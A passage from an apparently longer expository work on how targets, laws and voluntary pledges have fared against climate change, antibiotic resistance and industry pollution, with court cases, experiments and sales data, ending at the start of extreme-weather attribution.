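Jaeger and Jaeger argue that 2°C is best understood as a focal point, a number around which people can coordinate because each expects the others to use it. A speed limit works similarly. Drivers, police and road builders all need the same number, even though nothing special happens to a car at exactly 50 kilometres an hour.

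By this standard, the temperature limits have been quite useful. In 2018 the IPCC reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require the world to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero (removing as much as it emits) around 2050. Britain made net zero by 2050 a legal duty in 2019, and the European Union did the same in 2021. Governments responsible for most of the world's emissions have since adopted some version of the goal, though many have not made it law.

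Judges also used the limits to test whether governments were doing enough. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. It relied on the cuts scientists had calculated for rich countries under a 2°C limit. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court considered a national carbon budget of 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020, which government advisers had worked out from the Paris limits. The emissions allowed by German law would have used up most of this budget by 2030. The court ruled that this put too much of the burden on younger people, and parliament moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice described 1.5°C as the primary goal countries had agreed on, and found that they have legal duties to protect the climate.

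The limits also gave people a way to assess the combined effect of national plans. In November 2025 UNEP estimated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if countries carried out their plans in full, and by 2.8°C under the policies then in place. In 2015 Knutti and colleagues had put the likely range at 3 to 5°C. The outlook has improved, probably largely because solar panels and batteries became cheaper. Some governments subsidised these technologies for climate reasons and others to build up an export industry, so it is hard to say how much the temperature limits contributed.

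In 2014, the political scientist David Victor and the physicist Charles Kennel proposed abandoning the 2°C goal. Victor told National Geographic that the goal was "a combination of fantasy and irrelevance" because it let governments pretend it was feasible. In *Getting over the 2 degree limit on global warming* (2014), they argue for goals that governments and companies can deliver. No government controls the world's temperature, so a country can endorse the limit without accepting any particular duty. But the Dutch and German cases show that a court can turn a global limit into a national duty if the country's law allows it.

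### Why agreeing on a limit isn't enough

A focal point works best when everyone gains by doing what others do, as with driving on the same side of the road. Cutting emissions is different because it invites free riding. In 2012, Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg studied whether fear of catastrophe could overcome this problem.

In one experiment, groups of ten students played a game in which each could keep money or contribute it to a common effort. If the total fell short of a threshold, everyone lost a large sum. When players knew the threshold, most groups reached it. When they knew only that it lay somewhere within a wide range, contributions collapsed and groups almost always missed it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

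A simplified version shows why. Ten players can buy chips for €1 each, and every player loses €15 if the group buys fewer than 50. If the other nine have bought five each, the tenth can spend €5 to avoid losing €15, so even a selfish player would buy. If the threshold is instead equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100, one more chip reduces the risk of the €15 loss by one percentage point. That is worth €1.50 to the group but only 15 cents to the buyer, so a selfish player buys none.

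In a 2014 experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation returned once the range of possible thresholds became narrow enough. This is consistent with the players' financial incentives. If the threshold lies within a range of only ten chips, a chip bought within that range reduces the risk by ten percentage points and is worth €1.50 to the buyer, more than it costs.

This may explain why governments agreed on 2°C and then did so little to meet it. The target is precise, but it is a political choice, and scientists can't say where any dangerous threshold lies. A country that emits a little more therefore can't tell whether the extra emissions had any effect. The players were students with small sums at stake, and unlike governments, they didn't have to win elections and couldn't wait for cheaper technology. But the result also fits the ozone treaty, which relied on trade restrictions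 rather than fear of a threshold.

Barrett and Dannenberg later tested a version of the Paris system in which players set a group target, made individual pledges and then reviewed each other's pledges. The reviews led to higher targets and pledges but had little effect on how much players paid.

### Emissions and reversals

Human activity had warmed the world by about 1.37°C by 2025 and was adding about 0.27°C per decade. At that rate, warming will reach 1.5°C around 2030. Carbon Brief's *DeBriefed 6 November 2026* (2026) describes 2026 as "virtually certain" to be the warmest or second-warmest year on record, partly because of a strong El Niño, the natural warming of the Pacific that raises global temperatures for a year or so.

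Growth in global emissions has slowed, but emissions have not fallen. Total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 0.3% a year from 2016 to 2025, compared with 1.7% a year in the decade before, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). If emissions had kept growing at the earlier rate, they would have been about 15% higher in 2025. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset roughly two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause.

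Emissions from fossil fuels and cement will probably fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, though the estimate ranges from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%. The main reason for the fall is that the Iran conflict closed the Strait of Hormuz and reduced oil use. Emissions from fires and damage to forests in south-east Asia more than offset the fall, so total emissions will reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes.

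Some governments are undoing their climate policies. Edwards (2023), in *Is Climate Change Ungovernable?*, argued that climate policy can always be reversed and that more reversals by large emitters were likely. Australia had repealed its carbon price in 2014, two years after introducing it. Canada ended its carbon charge on consumers in April 2025. That July, the US Congress cut short tax credits for wind power, solar power and electric cars. In February 2026, a month after the US left the Paris Agreement, the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had been its legal basis for limiting emissions from cars.

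So far these reversals are hard to see in the emissions figures. The Global Carbon Project expects American emissions to fall by 1.3% in 2026, mainly because power stations are burning less coal than in 2025. But a power station or car lasts for decades, so the effect of a weaker rule on emissions appears slowly, and a later government can't easily undo that effect.

The Paris Agreement sets no penalty for passing 1.5°C. Grundmann predicted in 2018 that if governments missed their temperature targets, they might redefine the problem, perhaps by deciding that the warming was manageable. Officials increasingly talk of "overshoot", which means passing the limit and returning to it later by removing carbon dioxide from the air.

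Undoing 0.1°C of warming would require removing about 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Global Carbon Project calculates that new removal methods, which exclude planting trees, each year offset less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions, or about 2 million tonnes. At that rate, removing 220 billion tonnes would take around 100,000 years. Reforestation removes far more, but only enough to offset about half of the emissions from permanent deforestation.

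## Antibiotic resistance from 1945 to 2026: early warning without a turning point

Unlike carbon emissions, which could in principle fall to about zero once people have other sources of energy, antibiotic use can't fall that far because most of what the drugs do has no substitute. Surgeons rely on them for caesareans and hip replacements, and cancer doctors need them to keep chemotherapy patients alive. Any policy on resistance therefore has to keep the drugs effective while people go on using them.

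### How use breeds resistance

Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria, and 100 of them happen to carry a gene that protects them from the drug. Treatment kills all the others. The patient's immune system usually kills the survivors, but if it doesn't, they can multiply without competition. If they double every half hour, there will be a billion bacteria again within 12 hours, all of them resistant.

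An antibiotic also reaches the trillions of harmless bacteria in the gut, where resistant strains gain an advantage in the same way. Bacteria can pass copies of their resistance genes to other species, so a gene that spread among harmless bacteria may later reach a dangerous species.

The patient gets the benefit of each course of antibiotics, while the loss falls on everyone who may need the drug later. A doctor treating a feverish child often can't tell whether the cause is bacteria or a virus, which antibiotics don't affect. Prescribing is usually the safer choice for that child, but millions of such choices make the drug less effective.

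### Fleming, Swann and the farm bans

When Fleming accepted his Nobel Prize in December 1945, he told a story about a Mr X, who treats a sore throat with too little penicillin and passes the surviving bacteria to his wife. She gets pneumonia and dies because penicillin fails. The streptococci behind most bacterial sore throats still haven't become resistant to penicillin, but he was right about other bacteria. At one London hospital, the share of staphylococcus infections that resisted penicillin rose from 14% in 1946 to 59% in 1948. Few people worried, because chemists kept finding new antibiotics until the 1960s.

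Farmers had meanwhile begun adding small doses of antibiotics to feed, because animals that ate them grew faster. After resistant gut bacteria killed babies in hospitals in north-east England in 1967, the British government appointed a committee under the biologist Michael Swann. Its 1969 report recommended that farmers stop promoting growth with the antibiotics doctors depended on, such as penicillin and tetracyclines. The government agreed, but vets could still prescribe these drugs and sales soon recovered. In 1975 the bacteriologist H. Williams Smith reported that tetracycline resistance had persisted in the gut bacteria of British pigs.

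Swann's rule also let farmers use antibiotics that doctors didn't. One of these, avoparcin, turned out to be a close chemical relative of vancomycin, a last-resort hospital drug. Bacteria that resist one generally resist the other. In 1994 Danish farmers used 24 tonnes of avoparcin, while Danish doctors used 24 kilograms of vancomycin.

In 1995 Denmark banned the growth promoter avoparcin and set up DANMAP to track antibiotic use and resistance in animals, food and people. In chickens, the share of one common gut bacterium that resisted vancomycin fell from 73% in 1995 to 6% in 2000. In pigs it stayed at about 20% until farmers also stopped using a second growth promoter, tylosin, in 1998 and 1999. The genes for resistance to tylosin and vancomycin sat on the same piece of DNA, so tylosin use had kept selecting for vancomycin resistance. By the end of 1999, Danish farmers had given up all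 growth promoters. They used more antibiotics to treat piglets with diarrhoea, but their total antibiotic use in 2001 was less than half its 1994 peak. A World Health Organization review estimated that ending growth promoters raised the cost of producing a pig by about 1%.

The effect on people is harder to establish. In one part of Germany, the share of healthy people carrying vancomycin-resistant gut bacteria fell from 12% in 1994 to 3% in 1997, after the country banned avoparcin. But American hospitals had a serious problem with these bacteria in the 1990s even though American farmers never used avoparcin, so heavy antibiotic use in hospitals can evidently cause the problem on its own. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019* (2022) still calls the direct causal link between farm use and resistance in people controversial.

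The European Union banned avoparcin in 1997 and four more growth promoters in 1999. Pfizer, which made one of them, sued and lost in 2002, when a European court ruled that the authorities did not have to wait for proof of harm, the opposite of Kehoe's rule. The EU banned the last four growth promoters from January 2006.

Some farmers relabelled growth promotion as treatment, as some in Britain had done after Swann. Dutch sales of antibiotics for treating animals rose until about 2007 and fell by more than half only after the government set reduction targets. Across 25 European countries, sales for animals fell by 53% between 2011 and 2022.

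Hospital data look much worse. EU farmers are not allowed to use carbapenems, another group of last-resort drugs, yet bloodstream infections with carbapenem-resistant *Klebsiella* rose by 57% in the EU between 2019 and 2023. *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025), a report by the British parliament's Committee of Public Accounts, also found progress on antibiotic use in animals but very little on resistant infections in people. The government responded to the lack of progress with a new plan that set less ambitious targets.

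### Counting the deaths

The 2019 burden study estimated the death toll in five steps.

1. Count the deaths in which infection played a part.
2. Divide them by type of infection, such as pneumonia.
3. Divide each type by the bacterium responsible.
4. Estimate what share of those bacteria resisted each drug.
5. Estimate how much likelier a resistant infection is to kill.

The answer depends on what would have happened without resistance. Suppose a bacterium kills 1,000 people, 40% of infections with it are resistant, and a resistant infection is 1.5 times as deadly as a treatable one. Then 500 of the dead had a resistant infection. Those deaths are *associated* with resistance. If those 500 people had caught the treatable form instead, 333 of them would still have died. The other 167 deaths are *attributable* to resistance.

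| Millions of deaths a year (95% range) | Attributable | Associated |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.27 (0.91–1.71) | 4.95 (3.62–6.57) |
| 2021 | 1.14 (1.00–1.28) | 4.71 (4.23–5.19) |
| 2050, forecast | 1.91 (1.56–2.26) | 8.22 (6.85–9.65) |

The later figures come from *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024), which attributes part of the dip in 2021 to the pandemic, when people washed their hands more and met less.

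These ranges don't reflect every weakness in the data. For 2019, the models that sorted deaths by type of infection relied on detailed records from only 16 countries. The researchers also had to assume that resistance makes a given infection deadlier by the same factor in every country and age group. That assumption probably understates the toll in places where patients can't get a second drug when the first one fails.

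The forecast totals 39.1 million attributable deaths between 2025 and 2050, but most of the increase in deaths comes from population growth and ageing. The attributable death rate rises from 14.2 per 100,000 people in 2022 to 20.4 in 2050, while the age-adjusted rate falls to 12.4. The number of deaths forecast for 2050 is about a fifth of the 10 million a year that the economist Jim O'Neill projected in a review for the British government, though his projection included resistant malaria and HIV.

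### Why new antibiotics lose money

Alina Engström writes in the 2021 collection by Boin and colleagues that between 1987 and 2011 nobody discovered a new class of antibiotics that reached patients. Drug companies had moved to more profitable medicines.

A new antibiotic is most valuable if doctors save it for infections that nothing else cures, but this limits sales, and the patients who need it take it for only a week or two. If a company needs $100 million a year from a drug that 5,000 patients a year need, it has to charge $20,000 a course, while older antibiotics cost a few dollars. The American firm Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019.

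One remedy is to pay companies for access to a drug instead of for each dose. From July 2022, the health service in England paid Pfizer and Shionogi each up to £10 million a year for one antibiotic, regardless of how much doctors prescribed. In 2024 it opened a permanent scheme to other drugs and extended it to the whole United Kingdom, with payments of £5 million to £20 million a year depending on the drug's value. The Committee of Public Accounts calls the model "world-leading". But officials set the payments at roughly Britain's share of what a company would need worldwide, and Britain is a small part of the world market. The rest has to come from other countries, which can use the drug whether or not they contributed to its development.

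The United States is the obvious country to pay most of it. The PASTEUR Act would offer contracts worth $750 million to $3 billion per drug. Members of Congress introduced it in 2020, 2021 and 2023, cutting its total budget from $11 billion to $6 billion, but Congress has not passed it. Opponents argue that the government could overpay for mediocre drugs, because regulators often approve an antibiotic on evidence that it is not much worse than an existing one.

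New drugs may also matter less than the argument about them suggests. Naghavi and colleagues forecast that new drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, the group that includes *Klebsiella*, would prevent 11.1 million deaths from 2025 to 2050. Better hospital care and access to antibiotics would prevent 92 million, although that figure includes deaths unrelated to resistance.

### Why there has been no turning point

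There have been many alarming cases of antibiotic resistance. In September 2016, for example, a woman in her seventies died in Nevada of an infection that resisted all 26 antibiotics available in the United States. Newspapers around the world reported her death in January 2017, but the public never learned her name, and no law followed.

Most victims of antibiotic resistance are missing from the official count because officials assign each death to a single underlying cause. If a cancer patient catches a resistant infection through a drip and dies of it, they record a cancer death. The victims are also increasingly old, and old people's deaths attract less attention. Between 1990 and 2021, deaths from resistance fell by more than half among children under five and rose by more than 80% among people aged 70 and over.

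Antibiotic resistance also has no obvious culprit. Doctors, patients, farmers, drug makers and inadequate sewers all contribute to it, whereas tobacco had a handful of companies with incriminating files. Engström cites research on North American newspapers, which have written about "superbugs" since the 1990s but seldom explain how resistance arises. Coverage often makes resistance seem like a force of nature, so readers have nobody to put pressure on.

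Governments did act where one institution was clearly responsible. In Britain, MRSA, a resistant staphylococcus, became an issue in the 2005 election after years of stories about dirty wards. The government was already publishing the number of MRSA bloodstream infections at each hospital, and had told hospitals in England to halve them by 2008. Cases fell from about 7,700 in 2003–04 to about 2,900 in 2008–09. Israel controlled a national *Klebsiella* outbreak in 2007 and 2008 in a similar way, by isolating carriers and holding hospital directors responsible.

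These successes came mainly from hand washing, careful use of catheters and patient isolation, which stop resistant bacteria from spreading between patients. These measures did much less to reduce the antibiotic use that selects for resistance. Worldwide, annual deaths attributable to MRSA more than doubled, from 57,200 in 1990 to 130,000 in 2021.

### UN declarations and the case for a treaty

The UN General Assembly held its first high-level meeting on resistance in 2016. Its declaration contained no numerical targets, but it encouraged countries to write national plans and led to an expert group to advise on next steps. Most countries now have a plan, but in a 2023 survey only 11% were funding theirs.

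The 2024 declaration set a target of reducing deaths associated with resistance to 10% below the 2019 figure of 4.95 million by 2030. Negotiators replaced a proposed 30% cut in antimicrobial use on farms with a promise to reduce it "meaningfully". Naghavi and colleagues expect deaths attributable to resistance to rise by 13% between 2022 and 2030 without further measures.

Two years later, *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that action is far behind these commitments and that budget cuts have hit the UN agencies in charge. Britain decided in 2025 to end the Fleming Fund, which had helped pay for both global estimates of the death toll. Ministers are due to meet in Abuja, Nigeria, from 6 to 8 December 2026, and under the draft text they would recommit to their existing goals.

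Some lawyers want a binding treaty instead. In 2015 Steven Hoffman and Kevin Outterson argued that it should cover access to antibiotics, restraint in using them and rewards for inventing them, because a country that needs one of these has little reason to accept the others without it. Poor countries won't restrict drugs that many of their people can't get, and companies won't develop drugs they aren't allowed to sell widely.

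The main difficulty is deciding what a treaty would limit. The Montreal Protocol could cut CFCs everywhere, but the 2019 study suggests that more antibiotics might save lives in western sub-Saharan Africa, which has the highest death rate from resistance. South Asia may need fewer. Enforcement would also be difficult, since no government could decently threaten to cut off a country's antibiotics, and Hoffman's own later research found that treaties outside trade and finance rarely work without enforcement. Countries also need a treaty less when, as with MRSA, they keep much of the benefit of acting alone.

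### The evidence panel

The scientific panel has taken seven years so far, although a panel should be easier to agree on than a treaty. The expert group that followed the 2016 declaration recommended it in 2019. The World Health Organization consulted governments on the panel's terms in 2020, failed to get agreement and gave up, according to Boston University (2025). The 2024 declaration then invited four international agencies, for health, food, animal health and the environment, to set up the panel in 2025.

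Much of the argument since has been about who controls the panel. The first draft gave governments a strong role, as in the IPCC. ESCMID, the European society for infectious disease specialists, objected in its *Contribution to the zero draft of the IPEA founding document* that the UN had asked for an independent panel, not an intergovernmental one. The next draft gave decisions to a committee of 30 experts and reduced governments' direct involvement (Global Strategy Lab and ESCMID, 2025). That protects the scientists from political editing, but it also makes their findings easier for governments to ignore. IPCC summaries influence negotiations partly because governments have approved them line by line.

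The panel's funding is also an open question. Poirier (2026), in *The Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance*, lists sustainable funding among the things the panel has to get right from the start. By November 2026 the agencies had published its terms of reference, a conflict-of-interest policy and rules for choosing members, but had not yet set up the panel. Global Strategy Lab, in *Help shape the future of global AMR evidence and policy!* (2026), had expected that to happen "later this year".

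## 1964 to 2026: what voluntary industry pledges achieved

Companies can act before governments have finished setting up a panel to review the evidence. In January 2016, more than 80 makers of drugs and diagnostic tests issued a joint declaration on antibiotic resistance at Davos. It was a voluntary pledge, a public commitment that no law obliges companies to keep. Other industries have made such pledges about cigarettes, cars, bank loans and, since 2023, AI.

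To judge a pledge, it helps to know whether anyone can measure the target, who checks it, what happens to a company that misses it, and whether a government has threatened to legislate.

| Pledge | Measurable target? | Who checked | If a company failed | Law threatened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cigarette advertising, 1964 | In part | An administrator the companies appointed | Fine of up to $100,000 | Yes |
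| European carmakers, 1998 | Yes, for the industry as a whole | Governments | Nothing | Yes, in writing |
| US growth-promotion labels, 2013 | Yes | The drug regulator | The regulator could try to withdraw approval | Implied |
| US chicken, "no antibiotics ever", from about 2014 | Yes | The agriculture department, mostly on paper | Lost customers | No |
| Drug companies on resistance, 2016 | Hardly | Their own alliance | Nothing | No |
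| Net-Zero Banking Alliance, 2021 | Each bank set its own | The alliance, from banks' own reports | Possible removal | No |

### Cigarette advertising

The Frank Statement of 1954 had promised cooperation in general terms, but the Cigarette Advertising Code, which nine American manufacturers announced in April 1964, set specific rules. *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States* (Richards, Tye and Fischer) lists the code's aims as ending fraudulent health claims and advertising to young people, with an office to screen advertisements before they appeared. Models had to be, and look, at least 25. The companies hired Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, to run the office.

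The cigarette companies had good reason to adopt their voluntary code quickly. Three months earlier, the Surgeon General's committee had blamed cigarettes for lung cancer, and the Federal Trade Commission had proposed a health warning in every cigarette advertisement. In 1965 Congress required a mild warning on packets only, and barred the commission from requiring one in advertisements until 1969. The code probably helped the companies persuade Congress, though they also had loyal allies there from tobacco-growing states.

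Lorillard, one of the nine, left the code in 1966, but the industry went on citing the code for three decades. In 1988 R. J. Reynolds began advertising Camel with a cartoon camel, and the code's rule about the age of models hardly applied to a cartoon. Paul Fischer and colleagues reported in 1991 that 91% of the six-year-olds they tested could match the camel to a cigarette, about as many as recognised Mickey Mouse. Children who recognise a brand don't necessarily smoke it, but the code was supposed to keep such advertising away from them.

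The companies also ran their own campaigns against youth smoking. In 2002 Matthew Farrelly and colleagues found that teenagers who remembered seeing Philip Morris's "Think. Don't Smoke" advertisements were more open to smoking than those who didn't. But teenagers already drawn to cigarettes may have remembered the advertisements better, and some of the researchers worked for the foundation behind the rival Truth campaign. In 2006 Melanie Wakefield and colleagues avoided relying on memory by using television ratings to estimate what more than 100,000 pupils had seen. They found that the industry's advertisements for teenagers had no clear effect, but that older pupils were more likely to smoke where its advertisements telling parents to talk to their children about smoking ran more often.

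Internal papers suggest that the tobacco industry's voluntary measures were meant to forestall regulation as well as prevent smoking. *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon* quotes a plan to offer the health ministry youth programmes and a few marketing concessions, in the hope of settling the matter "for many years to come". In India, companies promoted a voluntary code shortly before the health ministry introduced a bill in 1994 to ban tobacco advertising, according to *Tobacco industry thwarts ad ban legislation in India in the 1990s*.

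### The European carmakers

The European carmakers' pledge was much more serious. In 1998 their association, ACEA, promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. The average new car had emitted 186 grams in 1995, according to Zemo's *European regulations for new car CO2 emissions enter into force*. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999) set an interim target of 165 to 170 grams for 2003. It also announced that the Commission would propose a law if the carmakers failed without a good excuse.

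The carmakers beat the interim target, with new cars averaging 163.7 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 2003. The average then fell by only one gram between 2004 and 2006. In 2008 it was 153.3 grams, according to the European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010). The carmakers had delivered about 70% of the cut they promised.

The target was an average for the whole industry, so no single company had broken the pledge. The public also couldn't see which companies were lagging, because the industry refused to publish figures for each manufacturer, as the campaign group Transport & Environment complained in *So big cars can be more fuel-efficient too!*.

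The law that followed, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009), fixed both problems. It set an average of 130 grams, phased in from 2012 to 2015, gave each manufacturer its own target, and required the Commission to publish each manufacturer's results. Until 2018, a company that exceeded its target paid €5 per car for the first gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. At those rates, missing the target by 13.3 grams, as ACEA did in 2008, would have cost about €1,020 a car, or nearly €12 billion for the 11.5 million cars its members sold that year.

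Average emissions from all new cars fell by 1.9 grams a year between 2000 and 2007. They then fell by 5.3 grams a year to reach 126.7 grams in 2013, a figure from the European Environment Agency's *Monitoring CO2 emissions from passenger cars and vans in 2013* (2014). The law was not the only cause. Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) also credits record oil prices and new car taxes based on emissions, and the recession changed what people bought.

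Much of the improvement also appeared only in laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation estimated that cars emitted about 8% more on the road than in the official test in 2001, and about 38% more in 2013. On those figures, official emissions fell by 25% over the period, while emissions on the road fell by about 5%. Both the pledge and the law relied on official test results, which manufacturers had learned to improve by more than they improved the cars.

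### Net-zero targets

Most corporate net-zero targets fall due around 2050, so it is too early to know whether companies will meet them. But many companies had earlier targets that ended in 2020. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, tracked 1,041 of these companies. Of these, 633 met their targets, 88 failed and 320 stopped mentioning them. Where the researchers could work out what had happened to the targets that firms had stopped mentioning, 63% of the firms would have failed. If that share holds for all 320, about 290 firms missed their targets, more than three times the 88 counted as failures.

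Firms that missed their targets faced almost no consequences. Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in their share prices, environmental ratings or the tone of their press coverage. Journalists reported only three of the 88 failures, all at companies that had admitted them. Yet announcing a target had improved a firm's ratings. The 61% success rate doesn't show that targets work, because a company can promise a cut it already expects to make.

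In a sample of 1,972 large companies, the number with a net-zero target rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026), in *Corporate net zero targets*, compared companies that had adopted a target with similar ones that had not yet done so. Emissions seemed to fall a little faster at the adopters, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Adopters got better at the more demanding kinds of climate planning, but some of that improvement came before they announced their targets, so the planning may have led to the target.

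The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which the United Nations convened in 2021, had almost 150 members at its peak. A new member had 18 months to set its first targets for the emissions it financed and another 12 to publish a plan, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *UNEP FI publishes Net-Zero Banking Alliance 2024 Progress Report* (2024). *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) used the European Central Bank's loan records and found that members did not then reduce lending to the polluting industries they had targeted any more than other banks did. The data rule out a difference of more than 2.6%. Members' borrowers were also no more likely to set climate targets or cut emissions. Three years is a short time for a bank with long-term loans, but the members' environmental ratings had already risen.

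Members began leaving the banking alliance after Donald Trump won the US election in November 2024. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that some American lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust law, so in this case banks faced a legal threat for keeping their pledge. In 2025 the remaining banks replaced their 1.5°C commitment with "well below 2°C", with 90% of those voting in favour (EHN's *Banks revise climate goals as shift toward net-zero stalls globally*). The alliance closed that October, leaving a set of guidance documents.

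### Antibiotics

Companies set no numerical targets in the 2016 Davos declaration, and they used much of it to ask governments to pay for antibiotics differently. That September, 13 large companies added a more specific roadmap, which included limits on the antibiotics their factories discharge into rivers. The signatories' own alliance writes the progress reports from a survey of its members. Reported research spending was at least $2 billion in 2016 and about $1.6 billion in 2018, though different companies answered each time. New antibiotics still lost money after the pledge, and in 2018 two of the 13 companies, Novartis and Sanofi, gave up their in-house antibiotic research.

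The strongest apparent success came in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked drug makers in December 2013 to stop labelling medically important antibiotics (those also needed to treat people) as growth promoters for livestock. All 26 companies agreed, and the change took full effect in January 2017.

| Year | Medically important antibiotics sold for US livestock (million kg) |
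|---|---|
| 2009 | 7.7 |
| 2015 | 9.7 |
| 2016 | 8.4 |
| 2017 | 5.6 |
| 2022 | 6.2 |
| 2023 | 6.1 |
| 2024 | 7.1 |

Sales fell by a third in the year the labels changed. The request was voluntary only for the drug makers. American law forbids farmers to put a drug in feed for a purpose that isn't on the label, so once 26 companies had agreed to change their labels, every farm had to comply. CDFA's *VFD Summary Report 2024* explains that a binding rule also began to require a vet's order for these drugs in feed. It is impossible to say how much of the fall was due to the new labels and how much to the rule.

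Asking the companies to act voluntarily was still faster than regulating them, and got a result in just over three years. The FDA proposed restricting penicillin and tetracyclines in feed in 1977, never acted on the proposal, and dropped it in 2011, according to Farm Forward's *The Most Medicated Bird on the Table* (2026).

The success was also incomplete. Farmers can still give healthy animals the same drugs to prevent disease, and more than 100 feed antibiotics have no limit on how long an animal can take them. Sales stopped falling after 2017 and rose by 16% in 2024, though the FDA notes that they were still 27% below the 2015 peak and that sales don't necessarily match use. In 2026 the agency asked drug makers to add time limits, but this was again voluntary. More than 60 groups have petitioned the FDA to end preventive use altogether (Wallace, 2026, *Greens’ petition targets livestock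 antibiotic use*).

Differences between species suggest that some of the industry's other promises mattered. From 2016 to 2024, antibiotic sales per kilogram of animal fell by 55% for chickens, but only by 17% for cattle and 13% for pigs, and they rose by 14% for turkeys. All four faced the same federal rules. Chicken companies had also promised restaurants and shoppers meat raised with "no antibiotics ever". However, chickens live for only about six weeks, which makes them easier to raise without drugs.

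Those promises didn't last. Tyson Foods dropped "no antibiotics ever" in 2023, and the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A did so in 2024. Both now promise only to avoid antibiotics that matter in human medicine. Sales of those antibiotics for chickens rose by 79% in 2024, according to EWG's *Sharp rise in livestock antibiotic use threatens life-saving medications* (2026). If companies are keeping the weaker promise, it can't explain the increase, because it still rules out these drugs. Chickens also still account for only 4% of livestock sales of these drugs.

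### Participants and non-participants

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary programme, so simply comparing members with non-members can mislead. Dietz and Hastreiter found that firms that later adopted net-zero targets already scored about 50% higher on climate management than other firms before adopting them. Unless adopters were matched with similar firms, some of that existing difference would look like an effect of the target.

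In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme invited companies to halve their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 1995, and total releases had halved by 1994. But the agency measured from 1988, three years before the programme began. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon estimated in 1999 that joining had cut companies' releases by 28% between 1991 and 1993. In 2007 two other economists, Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna, accounted for trends already under way and found that these, not the programme, explained the fall.

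Other studies found similar or worse results. In 2008, Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled data on more than 30,000 firms and found that participants in voluntary environmental programmes improved no more than non-participants. In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger studied Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's safety programme, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. During the years they studied, no independent body checked whether members followed the rules.

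Voluntary industry pledges are often weakly policed. *Legal and regulatory instruments for NCD prevention*, a review of health rules in rich countries, covers 27 evaluations of self-regulation, mostly of food and alcohol marketing. Only seven of the schemes had any enforcement, which in practice meant little more than asking a company to withdraw an advertisement or publishing its name.

### Do pledges delay laws or help to write them?

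Among these cases, pledges achieved most when a government measured the results and could act on them, as with the carmakers and the growth-promotion labels, although the carmakers still missed their target. A threat of law was not always necessary, since chicken companies cut antibiotics to please their customers. British farmers may be another exception, because livestock groups set many of their own targets. Sales of antibiotics for their animals are 56% below the 2014 level, according to FarmingUK's *Animal antibiotic sales remain 56% below 2014 levels despite slight rise* (2026). But the British government publishes the sales figures and had set a national target first.

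There are reasonable arguments for letting an industry regulate itself first. Companies know their products better than officials do, and *Healthy people and healthy profits?* notes that self-regulation costs the public little and may achieve better compliance than an unenforced law. The same paper lists preventing or delaying government regulation among the uses of self-regulation.

The carmakers' agreement did both. The 2009 law adopted its method of averaging emissions across new cars, along with the system governments had built to monitor the agreement. But European governments had wanted an average of 120 grams by 2005, or 2010 at the latest, and new cars didn't reach that average in the official test until 2015.

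The cigarette code contributed much less to later law. It produced no independent data, and Congress banned cigarette advertisements from American television outright in 1971. West German manufacturers had privately been ready to give up television advertising if the pressure for legislation became too great, according to *Inhaling Democracy*. Parliament banned it in 1974, but the law was much weaker than the companies had expected. An offer held in reserve can therefore limit a law as well as delay it, because legislators are tempted to ban what the industry is already willing to give up.

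## 2003 to 2026: attributing extreme weather to climate change

Promises to cut emissions do not help people whose houses have already flooded. In January 2003, the Thames came within about 30 centimetres of the physicist Myles Allen's kitchen door in Oxford. A weather official said on the radio that global warming might make such floods more common, but that nobody could blame it for this one. In *Liability for climate change* (Allen, 2003), Allen asked whether it would ever be possible to sue anyone for damaging the climate.

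Allen thought that if warming had tripled the risk of a flood, two-thirds of the risk would be due to warming, and the people who caused the warming could owe two-thirds of the damage. His proposal helped start event attribution, which estimates how much climate change altered the probability or severity of a particular extreme event.

### The 2003 heatwave

In the summer of 2003, a heatwave killed more than 70,000 people across Europe. In *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, Stott, Stone and Allen (2004) chose a threshold for average summer temperature that Europe had passed that year but in no other year since records began in 1851. They compared climate simulations with and without human influence, and concluded with over 90% confidence that human influence had at least doubled the risk of such a summer. Their central estimate was a fourfold increase, with a range of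 two to ten, according to the Encyclopedia of the Environment.

A doubling of risk matters in court because many civil cases depend on whether the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, and a cause that doubles a risk accounts for half of it. According to Resilience's *Climate change culprits could face court* (2004), Allen said the human share of the risk was "starting to reach the level where a court might find the emitters responsible".

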